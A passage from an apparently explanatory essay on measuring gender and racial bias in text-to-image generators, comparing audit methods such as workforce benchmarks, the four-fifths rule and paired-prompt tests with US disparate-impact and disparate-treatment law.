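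Classification errors are more worrying when they follow the stereotype. Dong and Wang cite research in which the background helped to predict gender even after the person had been removed from the picture. A classifier that associates hard hats with men would count too many men on building sites, so the audit would partly measure the classifier's own bias. Girrbach and colleagues reduced this risk by cropping each figure out of the scene before labelling it, though clothing left in the crop could still mislead the classifier.

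The labels can't capture the representation of people who don't fit the categories of woman and man. Dong and Wang borrow a distinction from the writer Julia Serano between traditional sexism, which disadvantages women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which punishes people for departing from gender norms. Counts of perceived women and men can be valid evidence of traditional sexism but are close to useless for oppositional sexism, because the formula for the female share leaves out anyone the classifier can't place. A generator that draws 60 women, 60 men and 80 people whom the classifier can't place gets the same share, 0.5, as one that draws 100 women and 100 men. The count also hides trans women and men, since a figure perceived as a woman gets the same label whether it represents a trans or a cisgender woman.

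Entezami and colleagues at least kept a separate label for androgynous figures. Dong and Wang also recommend reporting totals instead of drawing conclusions from individual labels. They suggest using a classifier's graded scores where possible, because forcing each figure into a category can distort the total.

### The elements of a claim

Even a perfectly labelled count of men and women in images supplies only part of a disparate-impact case. The other elements are the practice, the affected people, the comparison pool, causation, the justification and the alternative. Image generation has reasonable counterparts for causation and the alternative, and a partial one for the practice. It has weak counterparts or none for the affected people, the comparison pool and the justification.

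A disparate impact claim usually targets a specific practice, such as Duke Power's diploma requirement or Alabama's height minimum, which were both written rules. Occasionally an image generator has a practice that specific. Hammad and Sowah noticed that DALL-E 3 was rewriting their prompts, so that "A Doctor" became a description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. A provider could switch that step off and see what changed, though an instruction that names a gender is hardly neutral on its face. More often, an outsider can only identify the whole product as the practice. Prompt wording complicates this further. If "someone" yields mostly women and "a human being" almost only men, the skew depends on both the model and the phrase the auditor chose.

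Nobody applied to appear in the 100 pictures of teachers, so no woman was turned away. Women who teach, users who wanted a typical picture and children who see the result may all be worse off, but counting the men and women in the pictures doesn't measure whether they are.

Besides generating images, Entezami and colleagues asked language models to divide a class of 28 invented students into four software teams. When the models saw only names, men's odds of being assigned to interface design instead of core development were at most about an eighth of women's. If an instructor used the models to assign real students, unequal numbers would mean that men and women were given different work, whereas unequal numbers in the images are a difference in how men and women are depicted.

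An employment case compares the number of women a practice selects with the number who were eligible. The pictures of teachers include 17 women, but there is no number of eligible women to compare that with. The four-fifths rule is also hard to apply to images because it compares selection rates, which require that missing number.

Workforce figures give a standard of comparison for images, but they don't describe a pool of candidates, because the model doesn't pick its 17 women from among America's teachers and reject the rest. Rawlinson also relied on national figures instead of data on actual applicants, but her figures described people whom the rule would have excluded.

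An auditor is better placed than most claimants to show causation. An employee can't rerun her application as a man, but an auditor can repeat a prompt hundreds of times, change one word, or send the same prompts to another model. Gupta and Brown used the same 20 random seeds (the numbers that fix a model's starting noise) for every model and occupation. The combination of model and prompt almost certainly produced the skew.

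Finding the responsible component is harder. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes several places where a skew can enter. The part that converts the prompt into numbers may already associate "doctor" with men, and the part that draws the picture may then exaggerate the patterns it learned. Legal causation also requires an injury to someone, whereas the experiments show only that a model causes a skewed set of pictures.

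**The justification.** Alabama could argue that guards need to be strong, but the male skew in pictures of teachers has no obvious purpose. Usually nobody chose it for a reason, and a picture of a woman would fit the prompt equally well. The best available defence is realism. It might help a provider whose pictures of mechanics nearly all show men, since women hold about 4% of those jobs in the figures that Gupta and Brown use. It fails for teachers, because realistic pictures would include many more women. But a court can weigh a business necessity defence only against a job's actual requirements, and a prompt with no stated use has no requirements beyond its own words.

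**The alternative.** Contreras argues that a heavy skew is a design choice, because the share of men in images varies among commercial products, from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3. That is fair evidence that providers could do better, although a balanced total may hide stereotypes, such as surgeons shown as men and nurses as women.

Remedies have had mixed results. DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting came with female majorities in nearly every job, replacing one skew with another. Dai and colleagues tried rewriting prompts and adjusting the model's internal representation of them. The best versions raised a combined score for reduced bias and faithful pictures by up to 9.5 points when the researchers told the system which stereotype was involved, but by at most 2.9 points when it had to look up a relevant stereotype itself. Relying on users to specify gender doesn't always work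 either, since the open model Qwen-Image drew a man in response to every request for "a woman mover". A provider that wants exact demographic balance may also face legal limits.

### The dispute over benchmarks

Image generators have no applicant pool, so auditors have to choose a standard of comparison. Most use equal shares of men and women, some use workforce statistics, and a few use the model's training data.

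One argument for equal shares is that when a prompt doesn't call for a man, a systematic skew toward men comes from the model. Equal shares also avoid reproducing the effects of past exclusion on today's workforce. However, an even split among mechanics would show women at about 12 times their actual share and mislead a user who wants to know what the trade looks like. Hammad and Sowah raised this issue about DALL-E 3, which showed women as 73% of pilots when one survey put the real figure at 5.8%. They also asked whether engineers, executives or the public should decide.

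Workforce statistics are less objective than they seem, because an auditor has to choose which one to use. The broad US category for "scientist" is 48% female, but it includes physicists, at about 20%, and psychologists, at about 75%. Janitors are about 29% female and housekeeping cleaners about 89%, so the right figure for "cleaner" depends on which job is meant. Gupta and Brown, who discuss both cases, used a weighted average of 46% for cleaners. Their figure for teachers is also open to choice. Kamali and colleagues use a 2025 statistic for elementary and middle-school teachers, 79.2%, which would widen the gap in the worked example from 57 points to 62. All these figures are for the US, but the image generators are sold worldwide.

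Training data is the most sensible baseline for a developer who wants to know what the model added. Smith and colleagues summarise a study in which women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and about 10% of those the model generated. A gap like that suggests that something in the model or the prompts contributed. Even this comparison needs care, because Girrbach and colleagues mention evidence that the auditors' choice of wording can make a model appear to amplify an imbalance. A match with the training data would prove only that the model had copied a skewed collection. Outsiders usually can't make the comparison for commercial products, because companies such as OpenAI haven't published their training sets.

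Smith and colleagues reviewed work from 2022 to 2025 and concluded that precise ideals such as a uniform gender split are "largely undefended". They make the same criticism of matching real-world statistics. Using either target assumes that a particular distribution is fair. A generator can also produce equal numbers of men and women and serve women badly, for instance if its images of women match the prompt poorly.

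The survey distinguishes target fairness from threshold fairness, which audits tend to blur. Target fairness means naming an ideal and measuring the distance from it. Threshold fairness adds a rule for how much distance is acceptable, preferably with allowance for sampling error. Most of the audits that Smith and colleagues reviewed set a target but no threshold. They can report that a model is 33 points from equal shares, but they have no basis for calling that a failure or for calling 5 points a pass. Smith and colleagues accept this for exploratory work and insist on a threshold only when someone claims that a model is fair.

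Discrimination law can't resolve the dispute. In *Dothard* and *Griggs*, the practice determined the comparison, because a rule about height or schooling has to be tested on the people it screens. Title VII also doesn't require a workforce to match the population. So the doctrine gives auditors little support for presenting a departure from equal shares or census figures as discriminatory in itself.

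### An audit modelled on discrimination law

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the University of Virginia, tries to use the law more directly, although for race and not gender. It starts from the observation that courts and agencies often detect discrimination through proxies, neutral features that correlate with race. An employer's aversion to "ethnic" names can indicate national-origin discrimination, and a bank that refuses mortgages by neighbourhood may be excluding Black borrowers.

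Their audit puts proxies into prompts that request "a person from" a place, "a person with the last name" Chen or Charles, or "a person who works as" a software developer. They chose 50 examples of each type of proxy, generated 100 pictures per prompt with three models, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assign each figure to a racial category. They then calculated the total variation distance between the pictures and US census data. The average distance was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

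Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast have nearly the same overall scores, but Imagen overrepresented white people more and produced the fewest Black figures of the three models. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but produced the widest range of skin tones. The labels are also less reliable than in gender audits, particularly for Hispanic figures, where the human raters disagreed with each other and with the software.

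Mucher and colleagues don't endorse the census as the ideal. About 5% of US lawyers are Black, and they ask whether a generator should reproduce that share or depict a more equal profession. They aim to give schools and public agencies a measurement and let them decide what to do with it. They think this is legally safer than requiring vendors to meet racial targets, and they distinguish labelling pictures in an investigation from classifying people to hand out benefits. This is a sensible use of the law because it shapes how an agency might run an audit without turning the result into a finding of liability.

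The proxies are less legally relevant than the method's description suggests. When a bank refuses loans by neighbourhood, the neighbourhood stands in for the race of actual applicants, who are denied loans as a result. The audit uses the same correlation between place and race, but "a person from Baltimore" doesn't stand in for any applicant, and there is no decision for the correlation to explain. A count of female teachers falls short of a disparate-impact claim for the same reason.

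The method would also lose most of its proxies if it were applied to gender. In the United States, surnames and cities reveal a good deal about race but almost nothing about sex. First names would work, but a prompt for "a person called Emily" comes close to asking for a woman. That leaves occupations, which would require the same workforce statistics that auditors already disagree about.

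## What happens when the four-fifths rule is applied to images?

Most auditors of image generators lack a pass-fail threshold, which the four-fifths rule would provide. Researchers at the AI company Runway used the rule this way on Stable Diffusion in 2023. They kept the 0.8 threshold but applied it to a different ratio, which changes what passing or failing means.

### The rule in hiring

Federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 to tell employers how the government would judge their tests, interviews and other selection methods. One of those agencies, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), now plans to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact if an employer selects any race, sex or ethnic group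 at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest selection rate (EEOC, 2024).

A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of official questions and answers, gives the example of an employer who hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants.

- The white selection rate is 48 / 80 = 60%.
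- The Black selection rate is 12 / 40 = 30%.
- The impact ratio is 30 / 60 = 0.5, which is below 0.8 and usually indicates adverse impact.

Under the Guidelines, a gap that passes the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A gap that fails the rule may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting made the applicant pool unusual.

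The agencies' questions and answers include two examples with small numbers. In the first, an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The rates are 15% and 10%, so the ratio is 0.67, but the agencies wouldn't ask the employer to justify its methods on that evidence alone. In the second, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies consider it inappropriate to act on a result that a single different hire would reverse, though they would act if the pattern continued over time.

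The agencies chose a simple threshold over significance tests because many employers hire few people, and a significance test often fails to detect even a large, real difference in a small sample. The EEOC calls the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" for keeping the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies, and says it is not a legal definition.

### From guideline to fairness metric

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned the rule into a formula that software can apply to a data set. Applied to sex, with men as the majority group, their definition says that a data set has disparate impact if

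Pr(YES | woman) / Pr(YES | man) ≤ 0.8

where Pr(YES | woman) is the share of women who receive the favourable outcome, such as a job offer, and Pr(YES | man) is the share of men who do. This is still a ratio of selection rates.

Feldman and colleagues wanted to certify that no algorithm could produce a disparate impact from a given data set, without inspecting the algorithm. Their method tests how well the other information in the data, such as education, predicts a person's sex. Suppose an employer hires 40% of women and 50% of men, which is exactly at the four-fifths threshold. Someone who guesses that everyone with a job offer is a man and everyone without one is a woman will misclassify 40% of the women and 50% of the men, for an average error of 45%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In general, a hiring process at the threshold allows guesses with an average error of 1/2 − β/8,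 where β is the share of women hired. If nothing in the data can predict sex that accurately, no hiring algorithm that uses only those data can produce a disparate impact.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that their definition is incomplete. They noted that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" and that business necessity can excuse a disparate impact. The definition also ignores statistical significance and considers only the people in the data set.

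The four-fifths rule is normally applied to records of people who already had a sex before anyone made a decision about them. In an audit of generated images, the perceived gender is the output, so there is no separate outcome to compare between genders.

### The Runway experiment

In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023), Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues tried to make Stable Diffusion's pictures of people more varied. They wrote roughly 89,000 prompts combining 170 professions and 57 ethnicities with different genders, ages and settings, generated a picture from each, and used the pictures to fine-tune two versions of the model. One variant of the training used captions that named each figure's ethnicity and gender, and the other left those words out.

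They then gave every model the same 340 neutral prompts, with 10 random seeds per prompt, for a total of 3,400 pictures per model. Another AI model labelled the perceived gender of each figure. Its labels matched the researchers' on 99.9% of a sample of 750 pictures, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the results.

Esposito and colleagues cited Feldman and colleagues for the 80% rule, but they divided the share of figures perceived as women by the share perceived as men. They treated a result of at least 0.8 as the ideal. The last column below gives the reverse ratio, which their test doesn't use.

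| Model | Women | Men | Women ÷ men | Men ÷ women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 31% | 69% | 0.45 | 2.23 |
| Retuned without gender words | 61% | 39% | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| Retuned with gender words | 47% | 53% | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| SDXL, original | 32% | 68% | 0.46 | 2.13 |
| Retuned without gender words | 38% | 62% | 0.61 | 1.63 |
| Retuned with gender words | 31% | 69% | 0.45 | 2.23 |

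The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.45. The version retuned without gender words passes with 1.57, but it would fail if the rule protected men, because their ratio is 0.39 / 0.61 = 0.64. Esposito and colleagues described the rises to 0.89 and 1.57 as a significant improvement. They added that the model with a ratio of 0.89, whose images showed 47% women, was the more balanced, but they learned this from the shares of women and men, since both models pass the test.

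They overrode the test again when they retuned the model only on pictures of people with dark skin. Dark-skinned figures then outnumbered light-skinned ones by about six to one. That ratio is far above 0.8, but they said the outcome was not ideal.

The ratio also makes progress look larger than it was. The paper reports a 97.7% improvement in gender fairness, which corresponds to the ratio's rise from 0.45 to 0.89, but the share of women rose by 16 percentage points, from 31% to 47%.

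### Composition is not selection

What Runway calculated is a composition ratio, the number of women divided by the number of men among the generated figures. In hiring, the composition ratio depends on who applied as well as on how the employer chose:

women hired / men hired = (women's selection rate / men's selection rate) × (women who applied / men who applied)

In the EEOC's example, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.5 (30% divided by 60%), while the composition ratio is 0.25 (12 divided by 48). The composition ratio is lower because half as many Black people as white people applied.

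The two ratios can lead to opposite conclusions. If 100 women and 400 men apply and the employer hires 20% of each group, the selection rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1.0. But the employer has hired 20 women and 80 men, so the composition ratio is 0.25. If 400 women and 100 men apply and the employer hires 50 of each, the composition ratio is 1.0. But the selection rate is 12.5% for women and 50% for men, so the impact ratio is 0.25.

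The ratio of women to men among those selected is guaranteed to match the ratio of their selection rates only when equal numbers of women and men apply. Applying the 0.8 threshold to counts of women and men in pictures therefore assumes an equal pool, which makes it a version of the equal-shares benchmark.

The threshold also limits the gender composition of the images, whereas the hiring rule sets no limits on the composition of a workforce. A composition ratio of 0.8 means 0.8 women for every man, which is a female share of 0.8 / 1.8 = 44.4%. If the test also protects men, the highest acceptable female share is 55.6%, so an image generator can be at most 5.6 percentage points from an even split.

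### Pooled prompts

Opposite skews cancel out in a pooled composition ratio, as they do in an overall female share. A generator that draws 100 male engineers and 100 female nurses scores 1.0, the best possible result.

Real generators come close to this. *Debias Anything* (2026) cites measurements of Stable Diffusion 1.4 using four prompt wordings. Every nurse was a woman with all four, while 1% to 16% of firefighters were women, depending on the wording. With the wording that produced the fewest female firefighters, 100 pictures of each job would contain 101 women and 99 men, for a composition ratio of 1.02.

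Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, found something similar. They used Finnish employment statistics to choose occupations ranging from over 90% women to under 10%. The generator Ideogram produced 153 women and 138 men. The ratio of men to women is 0.90, so the overall output passes the four-fifths rule for both groups. But women made up 98.3% of the figures in the occupations with the highest share of women, and 7.6% in those with the lowest.

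Those shares are close to those in the Finnish workforce, so someone who thinks pictures should match employment might not object to them. Either way, the pooled ratio doesn't show the pattern, and it varies a lot between audits of the same product. Leppälampi and colleagues got 39 women and 272 men from DALL-E 3, a ratio of 0.14, although Hammad and Sowah had found female majorities in nearly every job they tested with it. The audits used different occupations and prompts, and the provider's hidden prompt rewriting may have differed too.

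The Guidelines avoid this problem because they apply to each job's selection process separately. An employer can't offset a shortage of women among its engineers with a surplus among its nurses. The Runway results give only one overall split for each model, so even the 47% model could be drawing mostly male engineers and mostly female nurses. *Debias Anything* avoids this by averaging each occupation's distance from an even split, much as the mean absolute deviation does.

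### Small samples

Testing each prompt separately leaves fewer pictures per test. Suppose a generator is fair, meaning each figure is equally likely to be a woman or a man. A sample of ten pictures passes if it shows five women and five men, but fails if it shows four women and six men, because 4 / 6 = 0.67, which is below 0.8. The chance of four or fewer women is 386 / 1,024, or about 38%, and the chance of any uneven split is about 75%.

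| Pictures per prompt | Number of women needed to pass in both directions | Chance that a fair generator fails for women | Chance that it fails in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 38% | 75% |
| 50 | 23 to 27 | 24% | 48% |
| 100 | 45 to 55 | 14% | 27% |
| 400 | 178 to 222 | 1% | 2% |

Hammad and Sowah generated 50 pictures for each of 30 professions. If they had applied the four-fifths rule in both directions, a perfectly fair generator would have failed for about 14 of the 30 professions by chance. They instead used binomial tests, which calculate how likely a result would be if women and men were equally probable. With 50 pictures, a result is significant in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level only if there are 17 or fewer women, or 33 or more. A result of 20 women and 30 men fails the four-fifths rule but could easily occur by chance.

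Small samples can also hide real skews. A generator that draws women 30% of the time will produce at least five women in about 15% of ten-picture samples.

The ratio causes similar problems outside image generation. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports it only as a secondary diagnostic and bases its conclusions on other measures. One of the two gender groups had only 69 documents, and the ratio averaged 3.56 across five training runs of the paper's new method, with a standard deviation of 0.73.

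Very large samples have the opposite problem, because a significance test will detect differences too small to matter. The Runway model with 47% women is 3 points from an even split. If its 3,400 pictures are treated as independent, that gap is about three and a half standard errors, which is highly significant, even though the ratio of women to men, 0.89, passes the four-fifths rule.

### Workforce benchmarks

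Suppose 80% of the figures a generator draws for an occupation are women, and women hold 90% of the jobs in that occupation. The simple composition ratio of men to women is 20 / 80 = 0.25, so the generator fails the four-fifths rule, and men seem to be the disadvantaged group.

An auditor could instead treat the workforce as the pool of applicants. Women make up 80% of the pictures and 90% of the workforce, a ratio of 0.89. Men make up 20% of the pictures and 10% of the workforce, a ratio of 2. Dividing the women's ratio by the men's gives 0.44, so the generator fails again, but now women are the disadvantaged group. An auditor who stopped at 0.89, without comparing it with the men's ratio, could say that the generator had passed.

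Gupta and Brown used Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to generate images of teachers, 55 of women and 45 of men. Measured against equal shares, the images pass the four-fifths rule for both genders, since 45 / 55 = 0.82. Measured against a workforce that is 74% women, the ratio is 55 / 74 = 0.74 for women and 45 / 26 = 1.73 for men. Dividing the women's ratio by the men's gives 0.43, so the images fail the rule for women. With a fixed threshold, the same images can pass or fail depending on which of the disputed benchmarks is used.

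### Whether appearing is a benefit

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to the fairness metric even when it is applied to decisions about people. They point out that "disparate impact" now refers to a body of law, to a finding by a court or regulator under that law, and to a number. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, and a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

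Watkins and colleagues trace the changes that turned the agencies' guideline into the formula:

1. The Guidelines say that agencies will generally treat a low ratio as evidence. The formula makes the low ratio the definition of disparate impact.
2. Selection for a job becomes any favourable outcome.
3. Race, sex and ethnic groups become any characteristic with two values.
4. The group with the highest selection rate becomes the majority group.
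5. The people in the data set become the comparison population, whether or not they are a suitable one.

The change in the comparison group helps explain why Runway's test passed the model with 61% women. The Guidelines compare each group's rate with the highest group's rate, so they can detect a disadvantage to either sex. Esposito and colleagues always divided by the rate of the group that stereotypes favour, so no surplus of women could fail the test. Watkins and colleagues describe a version that checks both directions, and some software accepts only ratios between 0.8 and 1.25.

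The metric has spread through software toolkits that calculate fairness measures for developers. Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven toolkits and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. The exception was Microsoft's Fairlearn, but they found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold there and, finding none, borrowed 80% from another toolkit. A developer who sees the result labeled "disparate impact" may think it settles a legal question.

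Watkins and colleagues also point out that the formula requires someone to specify which outcome is favourable, a problem that checking both directions doesn't solve. In a hypothetical example from the EEOC, an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record, which rules out 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94 and the practice passes. But Hispanic people are 2.5 times as likely to be rejected. The agencies said they would treat this as adverse impact anyway, because the national sample was large and the difference mattered in practice.

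In hiring, it is usually clear that getting the job is the favourable outcome, but appearing in a picture is not always good for a group. Showing more women among generated surgeons might weaken the stereotype that surgeons are men, while showing more women among generated crime suspects would be unlikely to benefit women.

Sexualised imagery is a harder test of the formula, because women are overrepresented in it. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) studied CivitAI, a website where people share pictures, along with image models they have adapted to produce a particular style, character or real person. In a sample of 40,636 pictures, software identified 29,073 human figures, with 6.24 women for every man.

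Runway's test would easily pass this collection, since 6.24 is far above 0.8. A test in both directions would fail it, but only because men are scarce (1 / 6.24 = 0.16). CivitAI had rated 85.44% of the pictures of women above the level suitable for all ages, compared with 73.66% of the pictures of men. This difference worried Wagner and Cetinic, and neither test measures it.

Those percentages are rates within each group, so they fit Feldman and colleagues' formula better than a simple count does. If the outcome is a rating above the all-ages level, the lower rate divided by the higher is 73.66 / 85.44 = 0.86, and the collection passes. If the outcome is a rating suitable for all ages, the rates are 14.56% for women and 26.34% for men, a ratio of 0.55, and the same collection fails for women. The formula can detect a disadvantage to women only after an auditor decides that sexualisation is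 the unfavourable outcome, and the four-fifths rule gives no guidance on that decision.

The CivitAI figures describe what people chose to make and share, not what a model generates from a neutral prompt. Wagner and Cetinic also cite evidence that software for detecting explicit content wrongly flags pictures of women more often than those of men. This bias could exaggerate the difference between 85% and 74%, but it wouldn't explain the ratio of six women to one man in the whole sample.

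### A threshold for screening

A simple ratio with a rough threshold can still help a developer who tests thousands of prompts decide which ones to examine first, much as the agencies use it to find employers who deserve a closer look. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) defends the ratio as a measure of the size of a difference. Its data covered thousands of people, so even trivial gaps were statistically significant, and a significance test couldn't separate them from serious ones. An audit with millions of pictures needs a measure of size for the same reason.

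People risk treating the four-fifths rule as a target rather than a screening tool. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) also describes the rule as an initial screening tool, but notes that employers have discarded tests that fail it, even objective ones. The provider of an image generator could make a similar mistake by adding women to pictures of nurses until the overall ratio reached 0.8, without changing how the generator draws engineers.

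The 0.8 threshold is also arbitrary. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) judged the same résumé-screening results by two thresholds, 0.8 from the four-fifths rule and 0.666 from a calculation of statistical significance. A ratio of 0.7 is discriminatory only under the four-fifths rule. For images, using 0.666 would lower the minimum acceptable female share from 44.4% to 40%.

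A sound version of the test would report each prompt separately, check for disparities in both directions, give a margin of error and state its benchmark. Gupta and Brown come close to this. They compared each occupation with a named workforce figure and recorded whether women were over- or underrepresented. They also marked 16 of their 80 combinations of occupation and model as only indicative, because those results were within the margin of error (about 9.8 percentage points) of an even split.

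Their pictures of teachers show how such a test could work if the benchmark is equal shares of women and men and the acceptable range is 44.4% to 55.6% women. Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced 17 women in 100 pictures, which gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 24%. The whole interval is below the acceptable range, so the model fails. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced 55 women, which gives an interval of about 45% to 65%. The 55% figure is within the acceptable range, but much of the interval is above it, so the result is inconclusive.

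A sample of 100 pictures with a result near 50% can't establish a pass, because its interval would be about 20 points wide and the acceptable range is only 11 points wide. With an even split, the sample would need about 310 pictures for the interval to fit inside the range, and any other acceptable result would need more. An auditor can usually generate more pictures, whereas an employer can't hire hundreds of extra people to settle a statistical question.

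Results also need to be reported separately for each wording of a prompt. Gupta and Brown divided their 100 pictures among five wordings, so each wording had only 20 pictures and a margin of error of about 22 points near an even split. They found that the share of men varied between wordings, with an average standard deviation of 13.3 points in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but chance alone would produce about 11 points if the true split were even. Contreras had only one picture per prompt from each of the 13 models, which is too few to give a useful interval for any one prompt and model.

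An auditor should choose the benchmark, and decide whether more women would be a good or bad result, before generating the images. Otherwise, an auditor who finds that women make up 80% of the images and 90% of the workforce could choose to report a failure for men, a failure for women or a pass.

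## Is drawing men and women differently disparate treatment?

Counting the women and men in a generator's pictures doesn't show how it draws them. If a user asks for a woman firefighter and the generator complies, there is no imbalance to count, but the picture may still show her smiling at the camera where a man would be holding a hose. Such a difference looks more like disparate treatment than a skewed count does, because an auditor can trace it to a single word about gender in the prompt.

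### The paired-prompt test

Auditors look for these differences with paired prompts, in four steps.

1. The auditor writes two prompts that differ only in the gender word, such as "a man working as an engineer" and "a woman working as an engineer".
2. The auditor runs both from the same random seed, so that they start from the same noise. Many generators turn that noise into a picture over a few dozen steps.
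3. The auditor compares features that neither prompt mentioned, such as pose, gaze, clothing and tools. Features that mark gender itself, such as a beard, don't count, because the user asked for them.
4. The auditor repeats the comparison with many seeds and averages the results.

This closely resembles the test for causation in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), where the U.S. Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids employers to fire people for being gay or transgender. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, asked whether sex was a but-for cause of a dismissal, meaning that the dismissal would not have happened without it. To find out, he wrote, one should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". He imagined two employees who are both attracted to men and differ in no relevant way except that one is a man and the other a woman. An employer who fires the man for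 that attraction but keeps the woman has fired him partly because of his sex.

A court has to imagine the same employee with a different sex, but an auditor can change the gender word in a prompt and rerun it a thousand times. Gorsuch also noted that an event can have several but-for causes. If a generator draws female engineers posing and female hairdressers working, occupation affects how it draws women, but the gender word can still be a but-for cause of the difference between its images of female and male engineers.

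Paired testers make the same comparison in person. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a housing group sent a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, and a white tester to ask the same company about apartments. According to their complaint, the company told Coleman it had no vacancies but told the white tester it did. The Supreme Court let Coleman sue even though she had never intended to rent, because federal housing law gave her a right to truthful information. The white tester, who had been told the truth, could not sue on that ground.

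### How generators draw women and men

In an early study, *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) used neutral prompts to make about 8,000 portraits of people in 1,016 occupations with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. The women looked younger and smiled more, while the men looked older and had more neutral or angry expressions. But software sorted the figures by perceived gender afterwards, so the women and men were not necessarily in the same jobs. A generator that draws every nurse smiling, and most nurses as women, could produce the difference in smiling without responding differently to the words "woman" and "man".

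Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, avoided this problem by asking separately whether a generator neglects women and how it presents them. They preregistered their hypotheses and generated 1,344 portraits in two rounds, four weeks apart, in March and April 2025. They used 576 pictures of "a person", "a competent person" or "a warm person" to measure neglect, and 768 pictures whose prompts specified a man or a woman to measure presentation.

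| Generator | Women among 64 "competent person" pictures | Are men's faces more prominent? | Do women smile more strongly? | Do women tilt their heads more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 27 | Yes | Too few smiles to compare | No |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0 | No | Yes | Slightly |

Stable Diffusion never drew a competent person as a woman, but it gave women's and men's faces equal prominence. Midjourney had no significant shortage of competent women but gave their faces less of the picture than men's. A generator can therefore do well on one measurement and badly on the other, which is a good reason to report them separately.

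Across all three generators, men's faces filled about 13% of the picture and women's about 10%, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. Women tilted their heads by 7.7 degrees on average and men by 5.6, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. The evidence on smiling is weaker because Weinmann and colleagues departed from their registered plan. They had intended to record whether each figure smiled, but nearly all did in two generators and almost none did in Midjourney, so the researchers measured the curve of the lips instead.

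They chose these cues in advance from psychological research, so they could not have discovered, for example, that men are shown with more tools. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) could find such differences because it started without a list of cues. It generated same-seed pictures of men and women in 20 occupations, from electrician (2.9% women in the US workforce) to hairdresser (92.1%), using four open generators: Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and PixArt-Σ.

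A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, described each picture without mentioning gender, calling each figure "the person". Chakraborty and colleagues grouped the recurring phrases in these descriptions into 533 to 599 concepts per generator, such as holding a tool or looking at the camera. They fixed this list before comparing women with men, so they couldn't choose concepts based on which ones showed a gap. The model then checked every picture for every concept.

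For each concept and occupation, the gap is the share of women's pictures that contain the concept minus the share of men's pictures that do. To find out what the occupation adds, they subtracted the gap in pictures with no occupation:

role-specific gap = gap with the occupation − gap without it

Suppose 25 of 50 female engineers and 40 of 50 male engineers are shown performing a task. The gap is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. If nobody performs a task in the plain portraits of women and men, the gap for those portraits is 0, so the role-specific gap is also −0.3.

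In all four generators, the men more often performed a task or looked down at their work, while the women more often posed, stood idle or appeared in a portrait-style shot. Men got the tools of the job, such as a hose, mop or gavel, and watches and glasses that no prompt had requested. Chakraborty and colleagues combined concepts about activity, gaze, body, framing and objects into a score for how closely a picture follows the generator's usual way of depicting women. The women's pictures scored higher than the men's by 0.42 standard deviations in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and by 0.83 in PixArt-Σ, with the other two generators in between. As a check, the researchers paired pictures of the same gender and found an average difference of zero.

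The gap tended to be larger in occupations that employ few women. But the ranking of occupations differed considerably between generators, so auditing one can't substitute for auditing another. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash described women as performing a task 6 percentage points less often than men in a sample of Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, but the gap was 19 points when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same questions. No human labelled the pictures, and the audit included no commercial generators.

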